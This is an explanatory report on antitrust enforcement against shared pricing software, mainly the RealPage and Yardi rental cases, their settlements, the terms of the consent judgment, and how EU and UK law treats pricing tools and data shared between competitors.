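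The two sides agreed to begin with one factual question, whether Yardi used one customer's pricing data to make recommendations to others. Yardi handed over its source code, and experts examined it. In an order attached to the Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025), Judge Michael Markman found that landlords entered their own rents but that the program could not use them to recommend rents to anyone else.

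The program did use some information about other buildings. A landlord could select three to five comparable properties for each type of apartment, and an optional feature used nationwide trends to predict how many apartments the landlord would have available in 30 days. Yardi collected some rents by having its agents phone landlords and pose as prospective tenants. The renters argued that these rents were commercially sensitive even if the public could obtain them. The judge agreed that publicly available rents could be commercially sensitive, but he saw no agreement to share them, because a landlord that Yardi had tricked into disclosing a rent had not joined a scheme to exchange rents.

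The renters also argued that using a pricing algorithm can be illegal even if the algorithm doesn't use competitors' data. That is right in principle, because competitors who agree to charge whatever a formula produces have fixed prices, even if the formula uses only public information. But the renters needed evidence that the landlords had made such an agreement, and they had relied on the pooled data to show it. In October 2025 the judge granted summary judgment to Yardi and two property companies. The law-firm blog Inside Class Actions called it the first summary judgment ruling on algorithmic price fixing.

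The California renters described the data flow in detail, much as the Atlantic City guests did, but their description did not match the source code. The Atlantic City account may be more accurate, but it deserves the same caution until someone has examined Rainmaker. The California judgment has not ended the Washington case, in which different renters are suing under federal law.

### The government's statements and MultiPlan

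The US government has tried to influence several of these private lawsuits without joining them, mainly by filing statements of interest, in which it explains to the court how it reads the law. The Department of Justice filed one in the RealPage litigation in November 2023. In March 2024 it filed joint statements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Duffy* and *Cornish-Adebiyi*.

The agencies argued that competitors can form an agreement through a shared algorithm without communicating directly. They also argued that agreeing to start from the algorithm's recommendations can be price fixing, even if each competitor remains free to charge something else. If courts required competitors to give up all control over their prices, few users of recommendation software would be liable.

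Courts do not have to follow such statements. The New Jersey district judge dismissed *Cornish-Adebiyi* despite the agencies' filing, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Gibson* although the Department had filed a brief supporting the guests. Goerlich and colleagues point out that the Department has kept its position under both the Biden and Trump administrations. It filed further statements in March 2025, in litigation against MultiPlan, and in February 2026, in a case about frozen potato products.

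MultiPlan recommends to health insurers how much to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. The doctors and hospitals allege that competing insurers used MultiPlan's tools and shared confidential data to keep these payments low. The insurers are buyers of medical services, so the alleged harm is a price below the competitive level rather than above it. In its statement, the Justice Department argued that competitors can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by jointly using a common pricing algorithm, and also by exchanging information. A federal judge in Chicago let the main antitrust claims proceed in June 2025.

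### Buying the same tool for independent reasons

Defendants in these cases say that they bought a useful product that their competitors also happened to buy, and that this is not a conspiracy. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, made this point to the Third Circuit by asking whether several petrol stations break the law if they use Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formula, and whether retailers join a conspiracy if they all buy the same firm's pricing surveys.

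The judges agreed that an entire industry can lawfully use the same software. They distinguished programs that firms run separately from a program that allegedly pools competitors' confidential data and turns it into prices that each expects the others to follow. They quoted a test that Maureen Ohlhausen proposed in 2017 as acting chair of the FTC. Under that test, if a man named Bob is not allowed to collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

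Ohlhausen's test works well for pooled data. It is less helpful if Bob advises several competitors but keeps each client's data separate, or if he gives them all the same advice based on public prices. His clients might charge similar prices without agreeing to anything. Or they might have hired him because they knew he would steer them all away from price cuts. To tell these situations apart, a court needs evidence of what the clients knew and why they followed his advice.

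A firm's legitimate reasons for buying the software do not rule out an agreement. A hotel may want better forecasts and also welcome an assurance that its competitors will not undercut it. The judges thought firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from their confidential data in the way the guests alleged. A hotel that expected vigorous competition would not want competitors to know how many empty rooms it had.

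Even so, a hotel might contribute data simply because giving the vendor more data improves everyone's forecasts. Better forecasts also do not necessarily make collusion easier. The judges cite a study by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, which found that better forecasts make firms more tempted to undercut one another when customers seem willing to pay high prices. So although pooled data would be strong evidence against the Atlantic City hotels, the guests would still have to show that the hotels expected one another to keep to the recommended rates.

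## The RealPage litigation and its settlements

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents. Lawsuits against RealPage and its customers have produced the most detailed public account of how a shared pricing program worked. They also led to a consent judgment, a court order agreed between the government and RealPage, that controls how the program may work in future. The order binds RealPage without a finding of guilt, and no court has decided whether RealPage or any landlord broke the law.

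Most of the detail comes from the government's amended complaint of January 2025 (Department of Justice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2025). The government's lawyers could draw on internal documents and testimony, which the Atlantic City hotel guests did not have when they sued. But the lawyers chose what to quote, and RealPage never had to answer them at trial.

### What landlords fed into the software

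RealPage offered three pricing programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), used nonpublic data from competing landlords. Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage acquired in 2017, relied mainly on figures that landlords entered manually after checking public websites or asking competitors.

Each client of YieldStar or AIRM agreed to share data that RealPage updated every night. The data included each tenant's rent after discounts, lease length, renewals, and rental applications. A landlord can look up a competitor's advertised rents, but it cannot normally see the rent existing tenants pay when they renew or how many leases will expire next spring.

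Landlords used the two programs to price about three million apartments, but RealPage had data on more than 16 million, because customers of its other products also agreed to let the pricing software use their data. RealPage staff also called landlords more than 50,000 times a month to ask about rents, occupancy and discounts.

The landlords' knowledge of this pooling matters to any claim that they had an agreement. A director at Greystar, one of the largest US landlords, testified that she understood that Greystar and its competitors had agreed with RealPage to share their data, and that RealPage pooled it. A potential client who said they had always liked the product told RealPage that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

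### How the software arrived at a rent

RealPage trained AIRM's machine-learning model on millions of leases and rental applications to estimate how supply and demand behave, and retrained it three or four times a year. RealPage applied the same estimates to clients across the country, so AIRM's recommendations to competing landlords tended to respond to market changes in similar ways.

Every night, the program priced each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in a building). It chose comparable buildings nearby and calculated the range of rents their landlords were getting. It also forecast how many apartments would fall vacant and how many leases the landlord would sign. If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, the program used competitors' data to estimate how renters would respond to a different price, and recommended a change. Even if leasing was on track, it recommended an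 increase when rents at the comparable buildings went up.

The program then turned the floor plan's rent into a price for each apartment, move-in date and lease length. It set higher prices for leases that would expire when many other apartments were due to become vacant. With a setting called "market seasonality", it also accounted for when competitors' leases would expire. This adjustment applied whether or not the landlord accepted the recommended rent, so a landlord that overrode every recommendation could still charge prices that reflected its competitors' data.

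RealPage also added rules, called guardrails, that overrode the program's ordinary calculations. Suppose comparable buildings charge $1,800 to $2,200 for a one-bedroom apartment, and a landlord in a weak market would have to charge $1,700 to sign the ten leases it wants. The program could recommend more than $2,200 but not less than $1,800. Instead, a "revenue protection" rule would reduce the target to, say, seven leases and find the rent that would earn the most from them.

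Other guardrails worked in the same direction. When a floor plan reached its target occupancy, the "sold-out" rule recommended the highest rent that competitors charged, even if the landlord had been charging far less. The "governor" recommended the price that the model had calculated as best if predicted revenue was higher than the day before, and a recent average price if it was lower.

High rents alongside empty apartments may have an innocent explanation, as may the Atlantic City hotels' empty rooms. The guardrails are stronger evidence of coordination because they blocked rent cuts that the model would otherwise have recommended. Refusing those cuts makes more sense for a landlord if its competitors refuse them too. RealPage might answer that guardrails protect landlords from bad forecasts and erratic prices, but no court has had to choose between these explanations.

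### How RealPage encouraged landlords to follow the software

Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rents, keep the previous day's or enter different ones. Managers could accept many recommendations at once, but had to give a specific business reason for each one they rejected. A pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee, reviewed the rejections and took disagreements to the manager's supervisor. At least 683 zip codes had a RealPage adviser who was responsible for buildings that different landlords managed.

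Landlords could also let the software apply its own recommendations. By default, this auto-accept setting allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn auto-accept on with limits of 0%, so it would never change a rent. After that, the advisers only had to persuade those landlords to widen the limits.

In June 2024, RealPage said customers accepted its recommendations less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. The government's figure for new leases is similar, at 40–50%, and far below the 90% that guests alleged in the Atlantic City case. However, RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted only if the final rent was within 1% of it.

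The government pointed out that more than 85% of final rents were within 5% of the program's recommendation. That is too generous a measure of how often landlords followed the recommendations. If the program recommended raising a $2,000 rent by 3% and the landlord ignored it and kept the old rent, that rent would still be within 5% of the recommendation.

RealPage also held monthly meetings for landlords that used its software. At one in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about fifteen minutes sharing their plans for renewal rents and discounts in the group chat. The representative from Willow Bridge asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" and added a smiley. In late 2022, after journalists reported on the software, RealPage began warning participants not to discuss prices.

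Landlords also contacted one another directly. In September 2020, a director at Camden asked an executive at LivCor how much LivCor was raising renewal rents. Camden then decided to raise its cap on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains.

These conversations resemble the emails between the poster sellers on Amazon and could raise antitrust concerns even without a pricing program. They strengthen the case against the landlords but make the case a less clear precedent for coordination through software alone, because a court might have inferred an agreement from the conversations.

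### From a news investigation to a federal case

RealPage's software came to wide attention in October 2022, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation by Heather Vogell. She reported that in one Seattle neighbourhood, ten property managers oversaw 70% of the apartments and all ten used RealPage's pricing software. Renters sued within days, and a judicial panel later combined their lawsuits in a federal court in Nashville, Tennessee.

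In December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw allowed the main class action to proceed. He found an agreement plausible because each landlord had given RealPage confidential data, knowing that RealPage would need the same from competing landlords and would use it all to recommend rents. But he applied the rule of reason because the alleged scheme ran through a software vendor and so differed from conventional price fixing. Judge Lasnik later criticised that choice in the Yardi case.

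The Department of Justice and a group of states sued RealPage in North Carolina in August 2024. In January 2025 they added six landlords as defendants: Camden, Cortland, Greystar, LivCor, Willow Bridge, and Cushman & Wakefield with Pinnacle, which the complaint counts as one. By then ten states had joined the case.

The government alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share nonpublic data. It also alleged that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to use the software as designed, and that these agreements together aligned the landlords' prices. A separate claim accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, in which the company said its share was 80% or more.

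The government relied on the combined effect of many agreements with RealPage to challenge price alignment without having to prove a separate agreement among the landlords. The Ninth Circuit later rejected a similar argument in the Las Vegas case, where the hotel guests had not alleged data pooling. Because of the settlements, the North Carolina court did not have to decide whether pooling makes a difference for RealPage.

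### Data under the RealPage judgment

RealPage and the Department proposed a consent judgment on 24 November 2025, and RealPage agreed to follow it while approval was pending. The Department explained the proposed terms in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

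The judgment distinguishes training the models from what it calls runtime operation, when the program calculates a rent. At runtime, RealPage generally may not use nonpublic data from buildings with different owners. The Department wants each recommendation to reflect only the landlord's own data and public information, such as advertised rents.

New buildings have no rental history for the program to analyse. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data until the new building has two years of its own. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for competing buildings, because two competitors' prices could then be calculated from the same demand curve. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data collected before 30 September 2024.

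The runtime ban has a potentially larger gap because its definition of competitors' data leaves out figures that a landlord enters itself. RealPage can't pass these figures to other landlords or train its models on them, but the ban doesn't clearly stop the program from using them to price that landlord's apartments. For example, a property manager might phone a competitor, ask about its renewal rents and type in the answer. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, asked the Department in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how much of this data RealPage could use and why.

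Any nonpublic data from other owners' buildings that RealPage uses for training must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. Most US leases last 12 months and only about 7% last longer, so the Department will treat lease data as inactive after 16 months. RealPage would therefore have to wait until May 2027 to train on data from a typical lease signed in January 2026. Even then, it may use other owners' rents to train only the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

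Old data could still reveal how a particular local market works, so the judgment also limits how precisely RealPage's models can distinguish between locations. It bars the company's three existing models from distinguishing between places smaller than a state, and bars any new model the company trains on nonpublic data from distinguishing between places within the country. The Department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the local rental markets in its complaint. The state-level limit works less well in a state such as Nevada, where most people live around Las Vegas, because a statewide estimate will mostly reflect one city.

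### Limits on the software's features and advisers

The judgment also changes the guardrails. Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the market range by the same percentage as they can rise above it. In the earlier example, a landlord that chose 5% could receive recommendations from $1,710 to $2,310. The minimum was previously $1,800. The range can no longer be based on competitors' nonpublic data.

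RealPage may not reduce a landlord's target number of leases, except to round it to a whole number. The sold-out rule may use only the building's own information, and the governor must limit increases and decreases to the same percentage, which the landlord sets. Landlords may still use auto-accept, but each must choose its own limits. RealPage may not make rejecting a recommendation harder than accepting one, or reward landlords or its own staff for acceptances.

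Under the proposed judgment, pricing advisers may still discuss rents with individual landlords, using public data and the landlord's own figures. They must swear each year that they have not passed on competitors' nonpublic data. But the judgment does not bar one adviser from working for competing landlords, as RealPage's advisers did in hundreds of zip codes. An adviser could give competitors similar advice without revealing any data.

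RealPage may still hold user meetings but may not discuss pricing strategies there, or market trends based on nonpublic data. A compliance officer or another person with antitrust training must attend. If a participant raises a forbidden subject, RealPage has 30 days to tell the government what happened and hand over any documents from the meeting.

### How the government can check compliance

A monitor selected by the Department and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, and the Department can extend this term by up to 18 months. The monitor may interview staff and inspect the source code, plain-language descriptions of the algorithms and records of how RealPage trains its models. In the California case against Yardi, this kind of access showed that the renters had misunderstood the software. RealPage's monitor will have this access without a lawsuit and can see whether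 the software changes over time.

The judgment lasts seven years, although the Department can end it after four. Within the first five years, the Department may ask the court for further measures if it concludes that the judgment has not fully repaired the harm. It may also bring a case over a violation for up to four years after the judgment ends, in case evidence emerges late.

### The landlords' agreements with the government

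Cortland agreed to a proposed judgment on 7 January 2025, the same day the government added it to the lawsuit. Greystar followed in August 2025 and LivCor in December, according to the filings listed in the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. The Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (July 2026) explains its settlement with Willow Bridge. The Department has also proposed a settlement with Pinnacle.

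The landlord judgments all aim to stop landlords from using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents and from exchanging such data with competitors. They partly close the gap for figures that landlords enter themselves, but only for landlords that have settled.

The judgments differ in how much supervision they impose. When the Department announced the Cortland settlement, it said that Cortland would need a court-appointed monitor to use outside pricing software. Greystar needs one only if the software lacks a certification that it meets the judgment's terms. This gives software companies a commercial reason to comply, because a landlord can avoid a monitor by choosing a certified product. Greystar also agreed not to attend RealPage's meetings of competing landlords.

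A later judgment involving a landlord, published by the Department of Justice, clarifies that information does not become nonpublic merely because a third party sells it by subscription. That protects ordinary market research, but it may lead to disputes over data services that landlords can buy and renters would never see.

### Which claims remain open

The federal judgment settles only the Department's claims against RealPage. In May 2026, North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's case against the company was still active. The *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, from March, lists nine states as plaintiffs and no longer includes Washington, which had joined the amended complaint.

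The states have also settled with landlords. Greystar and LivCor each agreed to pay them $7 million, and the court approved LivCor's deal with nine attorneys general in June (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). The District of Columbia is pursuing separate claims. Two landlords there agreed to pay $1.4 million in June (Brown, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*, 2026), and two more agreed to pay $9.3 million in September (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

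The largest payment comes from the renters' class action in Tennessee, where 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay $359.9 million. The settlement covers people who rented directly from landlords licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. The court approved it on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. About $222 million remains for renters after about $120 million in lawyers' fees and other deductions, but before the costs of notifying renters and processing claims.

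Reports differ on whether this ended the class action. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) presented it as the end of the case, while IBTimes UK reported that claims against RealPage and the landlords that had not settled were continuing. The IBTimes UK account fits the other evidence better, since the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, describes settlements with only "certain Defendants", and the approved deductions include $3.5 million for future litigation.

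The landlords deny wrongdoing. Their settlement with the renters does not by itself resolve government claims against the same companies, including Camden.

### Estimates of the effect on rents

Economists have tried to measure the harm separately from the litigation. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a 2024 working paper by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, matched property managers' adoption of pricing software with the rents and occupancy of their buildings. Managers with the software raised rents and accepted more vacancies when the economy was strong, and cut rents and filled more apartments when it was weak. This pattern suggests that the software helped managers respond to demand, which they could do without coordinating.

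The researchers then tested for coordination. They estimated how renters choose among buildings, and used the results to compare a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which landlords using the same software maximise their combined profit. The data fitted the combined-profit model better. The researchers estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment, or about $1.3 billion a year across some 4.2 million apartments.

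In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher cost, averaging $70 a month for renters in buildings that used pricing algorithms and totaling $3.8 billion in 2023. The Council estimated what rents would have been if the landlords had competed, so its figure assumes that they coordinated. It also published the estimate while the government was suing RealPage.

For the class settlement, the renters' side used estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500. Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 is just below this range, and the Council's $70 is towards the lower end. The settlement fund is less than a tenth of what the Council estimated renters lost in 2023 alone, though a settlement also reflects the chance that the renters would have failed in court.

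Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence is the most informative of the three because they tested for coordination. Their test depends on how well they modelled renters' choices, and it cannot show whether landlords had an agreement. Their finding about weak markets also seems to conflict with the government's claim that RealPage's software resisted rent cuts. Both could be true if the software cut rents sooner than human managers did, but by less than landlords would have cut them under full competition.

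RealPage did not directly address these estimates in its 2024 defence. The company said its software used anonymous, aggregated data and that landlords could not see competitors' prices. This matters little to renters if the recommended rents reflect those prices anyway. RealPage's point about rejected recommendations is more relevant, but Calder-Wang and Kim studied the rents landlords charged, whether or not those rents matched the software's recommendations.

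### Whether the judgment is a blueprint

The judgment gives other software companies an unusually concrete guide to what the government considers acceptable. RealPage's chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, welcomed its "clarity and stability", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The judgment also avoids much of the difficulty that Turner saw in remedies for tacit collusion, because it regulates the software's data and rules, which a monitor can inspect.

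Critics have reason to doubt how much the settlement will change. RealPage paid no penalty, admitted no wrongdoing, and had already made some of the promised changes, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). The American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules for competing landlords. The Justice Department received eight public comments and stood by the settlement in its *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026).

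The Institute's question points to the judgment's main weakness, which is that competing landlords can still use the same models, trained on the same old data, to respond to the same advertised rents. The new terms should help considerably if pooled data or one-sided guardrails caused the high rents, but they will help much less if the cause was many landlords following similar pricing rules.

The judgment also has limited force as a legal precedent. It binds only RealPage, and renters cannot use it as initial proof of a violation in their own lawsuits. The Department said it chose the data limits for this industry. A year-old rent usually belongs to an expired lease, but hotel room rates may be out of date within days, so the same age limit would make little sense for hotels.

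The public may not learn directly whether the judgment is working, because the monitor's reports to the government are confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure. Researchers can still compare rents before and after RealPage changed its software, though landlords may have changed their behaviour earlier, when the lawsuits began.

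## How the EU and the UK treat pricing tools shared by competitors

In the EU and the UK, competitors that use the same software can break the law without agreeing on a price if they knowingly cooperate through the software or if it passes sensitive information between them. An authority still has to connect the competitors to one another, but it often needs less evidence than a US plaintiff needs to prove the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The leading case concerns a Lithuanian travel-booking system and a message that some of its users said they had never read.

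### The discount cap on a travel platform

Eturas ran E-TURAS, an online booking system that travel agencies licensed so they could sell package holidays on their own websites. The licence did not allow Eturas to change the agencies' prices. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which describes what happened next.

On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas emailed at least one agency, under the heading "Vote", to ask whether to reduce the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator wrote to at least two agencies through the internal mail that, in light of the agencies' proposals and wishes, Eturas would cap online discounts at 3% to preserve commissions and "normalise the conditions of competition". From 14:00 the system would automatically reduce any larger discount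 to 3%. An agency could still give a customer a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

One of the agencies reported the discount cap to Lithuania's Competition Council. In June 2012 the Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken Article 101. It imposed fines totalling 5 million litas but did not fine the agency that had reported the cap. The Council reasoned that any agency that did not object could assume that the others would apply the cap too, so the agencies had in effect told one another what discounts they would offer. The law firm Cooley stresses in *European Court Provides Guidance on Application of Antitrust Rules to IT Platforms* (2016) that this finding did not rest on evidence of collusion between the agencies themselves.

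The agencies replied that Eturas had acted alone. Some said they had not received or read the message, because E-TURAS brought in very little of their business. Others had sold nothing through the system while the cap was in force. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court doubted that it could punish an agency over a message the agency might never have opened, and asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

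### Knowledge and silence

The Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that sending a message does not prove that anyone read it, and that presuming it does would violate the presumption of innocence. The cap in the software was not enough to prove this either. But a national court could presume that an agency knew of the message if other "objective and consistent" evidence supported this and the agency had a realistic chance to show that it had not received or looked at the message.

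Once an authority has proved that a travel agency knew of the message, the court may presume that the agency took part in a concerted practice. The agency can rebut this presumption by reporting the scheme to the authorities or publicly distancing itself from it. Distancing normally means telling the other participants, but these agencies could not know who else had received the message, so a clear objection to Eturas would be enough. An agency could also rebut the presumption by showing that it had systematically given discounts above the cap.

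Suppose four agencies receive the message. The first never opens it. The second opens it and writes to Eturas to object. The third says nothing but takes the extra steps needed to keep giving its customers a 5% discount. The fourth is the only one likely to be liable, because it reads the message, says nothing and lets the software reduce its discounts.

The Lithuanian court then divided the actual agencies in much the same way. According to an article on *Eturas* by two lawyers at Bristows (Lawrance and Linsner, 2017), it held liable only those that knew of the cap and did not oppose it. It cleared those that had objected and those whose knowledge the Council had not proved. Some agencies had admitted that they knew, so the case gives little guidance on what evidence would be enough without an admission.

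The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had found a tacit agreement on facts that a US plaintiff would use to argue for a rim. Mondaq's *EU court considers antitrust liability for failing to react* reports that he relied on the fact that each agency had received the notice, knew that the others had too, and could infer that they would comply. EU law therefore also looks for a link between the competitors, but it differs from US law in who has to explain an agency's silence. Some agencies said that they had stayed on E-TURAS because no other system was available and building their own would have cost too much. A US court might see that as a sign of independent conduct, which the plaintiff would have to overcome. In the EU, an agency that knew of the cap would still have to show that it had objected to it or ignored it.

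Firms that leave their messages unread may still be liable, even though the rule depends on knowledge. Lawrance and Linsner warn against deliberate ignorance, and in *VM Remonts*, another judgment from 2016, the Court extended liability to firms that could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk.

Eturas also announced its cap explicitly, whereas competitors whose data feeds a shared pricing program receive no such message from it. The nearest equivalent may be the vendor's sales pitch, such as Cendyn's alleged promise to the Atlantic City hotels that they would all benefit from one another's data. An authority would have to show that the customers understood the pitch that way.

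### When sharing information is itself illegal

Competitors can also violate Article 101 by exchanging information, even if they never discuss what to charge. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note for an OECD meeting, sets out the current law. An authority must show that the exchange could reduce the competitors' uncertainty about one another's future conduct, and one disclosure by one firm can be enough. If a firm receives sensitive information from a competitor and stays in the market, the law presumes that the firm took it into account. To rebut this, the firm has to make clear that it does not want the information, or report the exchange.

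Sensitive information includes prices, costs, capacity, production and anything else about strategy that firms would have no incentive to reveal to each other in a competitive market. The number of rooms a hotel has left for next weekend would probably qualify. Information that everyone can easily obtain is usually not sensitive, but the European Commission does not consider it easy to obtain if the cost of collecting it would deter other firms. The rents that RealPage's staff gathered by phone might therefore count as sensitive, even though any prospective tenant could have asked for them.

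Old information is less of a concern because it reveals little about what a competitor will do next. The Commission's guidelines suggest that data may count as historical when it is several times older than the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract length. With 12-month leases, that could mean waiting two or three years or longer, whereas RealPage may train its models on data from expired leases once the data is 12 months old. The comparison is imprecise because the software revised rents daily, which suggests a much shorter pricing cycle.

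In a market with a few stable competitors, even averaged or combined figures may help them coordinate. The OECD reported in 2026 that economists have become more cautious about aggregated data, which can still matter if a firm can use it to work out fairly precisely what its rivals are doing.

The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, revised in 2023, apply these principles to software. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, competitors that agree to use a common pricing algorithm restrict competition by object, like any other price fixers. A firm that independently uses a pricing tool with public data in principle acts lawfully. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines information exchange* describes a case between these two, in which one technology company combines sensitive information in a pricing tool that several competitors can use. That may amount to collusion between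 the competitors, even if each deals only with the technology company.

According to another law firm, Mills & Reeve, the guidelines also mean that using an algorithm to execute a pricing rule is likely to fall under Article 101, even if the companies have not explicitly agreed to align future prices. Companies cannot avoid liability by blaming the software, because the Commission treats an algorithm as under its user's control, much like an employee or consultant.

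The CMA's guidance on cooperation between competitors also covers data pooling and algorithms. A&O Shearman's *Antitrust and information exchange* finds many similarities between this guidance and the Commission's, though the CMA gives more detailed advice and examples on several topics. The CMA considers information competitively sensitive when it reduces uncertainty in the market and can influence another business's strategy. That test, like the Commission's, depends on what competitors can do with the information, so a vendor does not avoid it by converting raw figures into a recommended price.

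### Alignment through code and through data

A vendor can align its customers' prices without passing data between them. *Algorithms and Competition*, a 2019 joint study by France's Autorité de la concurrence and Germany's competition authority, makes this point and distinguishes alignment at the level of the code from alignment at the level of the data.

Alignment through code occurs when competitors' programs follow the same method. At the extreme, the programs are identical and may produce identical prices. A vendor can also adapt its program to each customer but keep some of the pricing logic the same. In E-TURAS, for example, the agencies chose their own prices and the software limited only their discounts. Software that only recommends prices can have a similar effect.

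Alignment through data occurs when competitors' programs draw on the same information. In its most direct form, the software lets competitors see one another's figures. Spain's competition authority found in 2019 that tobacco companies had used a feature of a distributor's platform to share their aggregated sales with each other. A vendor might also pool its customers' data and set prices that maximise their combined profit.

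A less obvious form is possible even if the program is set to maximise each customer's profit separately. Suppose a vendor trains a model on one hotel's bookings and then uses it to advise the hotel across the street. Neither hotel sees the other's bookings, but patterns the model learned from the first hotel's data may influence the second hotel's rates. This can happen once, when the vendor adapts an existing model to a new customer, or repeatedly, each time it retrains the model. Competitors' prices may also become more alike simply because the vendor gives them all the same public data, when they might otherwise have used different sources with different errors.

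The authorities would apply the ordinary rules on information exchange to shared data, whereas shared code could amount to price fixing if competitors use identical algorithms. If only part of the pricing logic is the same, shared code might still reduce uncertainty between competitors. The authorities would also consider how much of the market uses the software. They accept that efficiencies can count in a firm's favour, and cite a case involving Webtaxi in Luxembourg as an example.

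RealPage's earlier software aligned landlords in both ways, and the US judgment restricts the data more tightly than the code.

In either case, a customer is liable only if it knew of the anticompetitive conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt report on algorithms and competition* (2020) also highlights this test. The authorities distinguish competitors that know they share an algorithm from those that do not. Many firms would find it hard to claim ignorance, because vendors often name their existing customers to attract new ones. A firm is in a better position if its contract forbids the vendor to use its data for anyone else, because it might then argue that it could not have foreseen the vendor's breach.

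The study also bears on the defence that customers often reject a program's recommendations. An agency could escape liability in *Eturas* by systematically exceeding the cap. The French and German authorities note that departing from a program's advice may undermine coordination, but that the advice could still reduce uncertainty about what competitors will do. A landlord that rejected half of its recommendations might therefore have at most a partial defence, especially if it followed the other half.

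### The CMA's investigation of hotel chains

The CMA has been investigating Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar since 24 February 2026, and announced the investigation on 2 March. According to its *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), the CMA suspects that the hotel chains shared competitively sensitive information through a data provider, which may infringe the Chapter I prohibition. The CMA identified the service as STR, an analytics tool that CoStar owns and that many hotels have used for years.

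According to AltexSoft's *UK Regulator Questions Hotel Data Use by Hilton, IHG, Marriott*, hotels submit performance data to STR and can see measures such as the average daily rate, occupancy and revenue per room, typically for a group of competing hotels. On this description, STR provides benchmarks and each hotel sets its own rates, whereas Rainmaker allegedly calculated a rate and uploaded it to the hotel's system.

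A benchmark can still affect competition. Suppose a hotel compares itself with three rivals and learns that their average rate has risen from £150 to £160 while their occupancy has fallen. It cannot tell which rivals raised their rates, but it can see that the group is accepting some empty rooms to keep rates up. The hotel may then be less inclined to cut its own rates to fill rooms. The same report could also strengthen competition, for example if a hotel discovers that it is losing guests because it charges too much. The effect probably depends on how recent and detailed the figures are and how many hotels are in each group.

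The CMA planned to gather information until August 2026. As of June, it had not decided whether it had enough evidence for a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case. It has not found that any of the four companies broke the law. CoStar said it was surprised by the CMA's interest in a long-standing benchmarking service that governments also use, according to BTN Europe's *UK's CMA launches investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott*. CoStar and IHG have said they will cooperate (Reuters' *UK watchdog probing Hilton, IHG, Marriott, CoStar for data sharing* (2026)).

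US hotel guests had already sued CoStar and six hotel companies over STR in February 2024. The CMA treats its case as separate from proceedings elsewhere and may have less to prove. If the figures were sensitive enough and the hotels knowingly exchanged them, the CMA would not need to show that the hotels agreed to raise their rates.

### Other investigations in Europe

According to Paul Weiss, European Commission officials have confirmed that several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing are under way, but the Commission had made none of them public by March 2026. The Commission was also preparing a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion. Without the names of the companies or details of the conduct involved, outsiders cannot tell how many of these investigations concern shared software.

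The Commission is separately looking at information that competitors exchange in public, for instance through press releases and calls with investors. A company may tell investors that its costs are rising, but if it also explains how it will respond, it may be signalling its plans to competitors. This matters for pricing software because it shows that the Commission does not regard information as harmless just because it is public.

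National authorities have also acted, though mostly on problems other than shared pricing tools. The Dutch and Italian authorities have opened investigations into airlines that use dynamic and algorithmic pricing. These investigations do not necessarily involve collusion, because an airline can use software on its own to raise fares as seats sell. Germany's authority prohibited a major online platform from using algorithms to control the prices of the independent sellers on its site. That case concerned abuse of a dominant position, which one company can commit by itself.

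### A broader rule with fewer decisions

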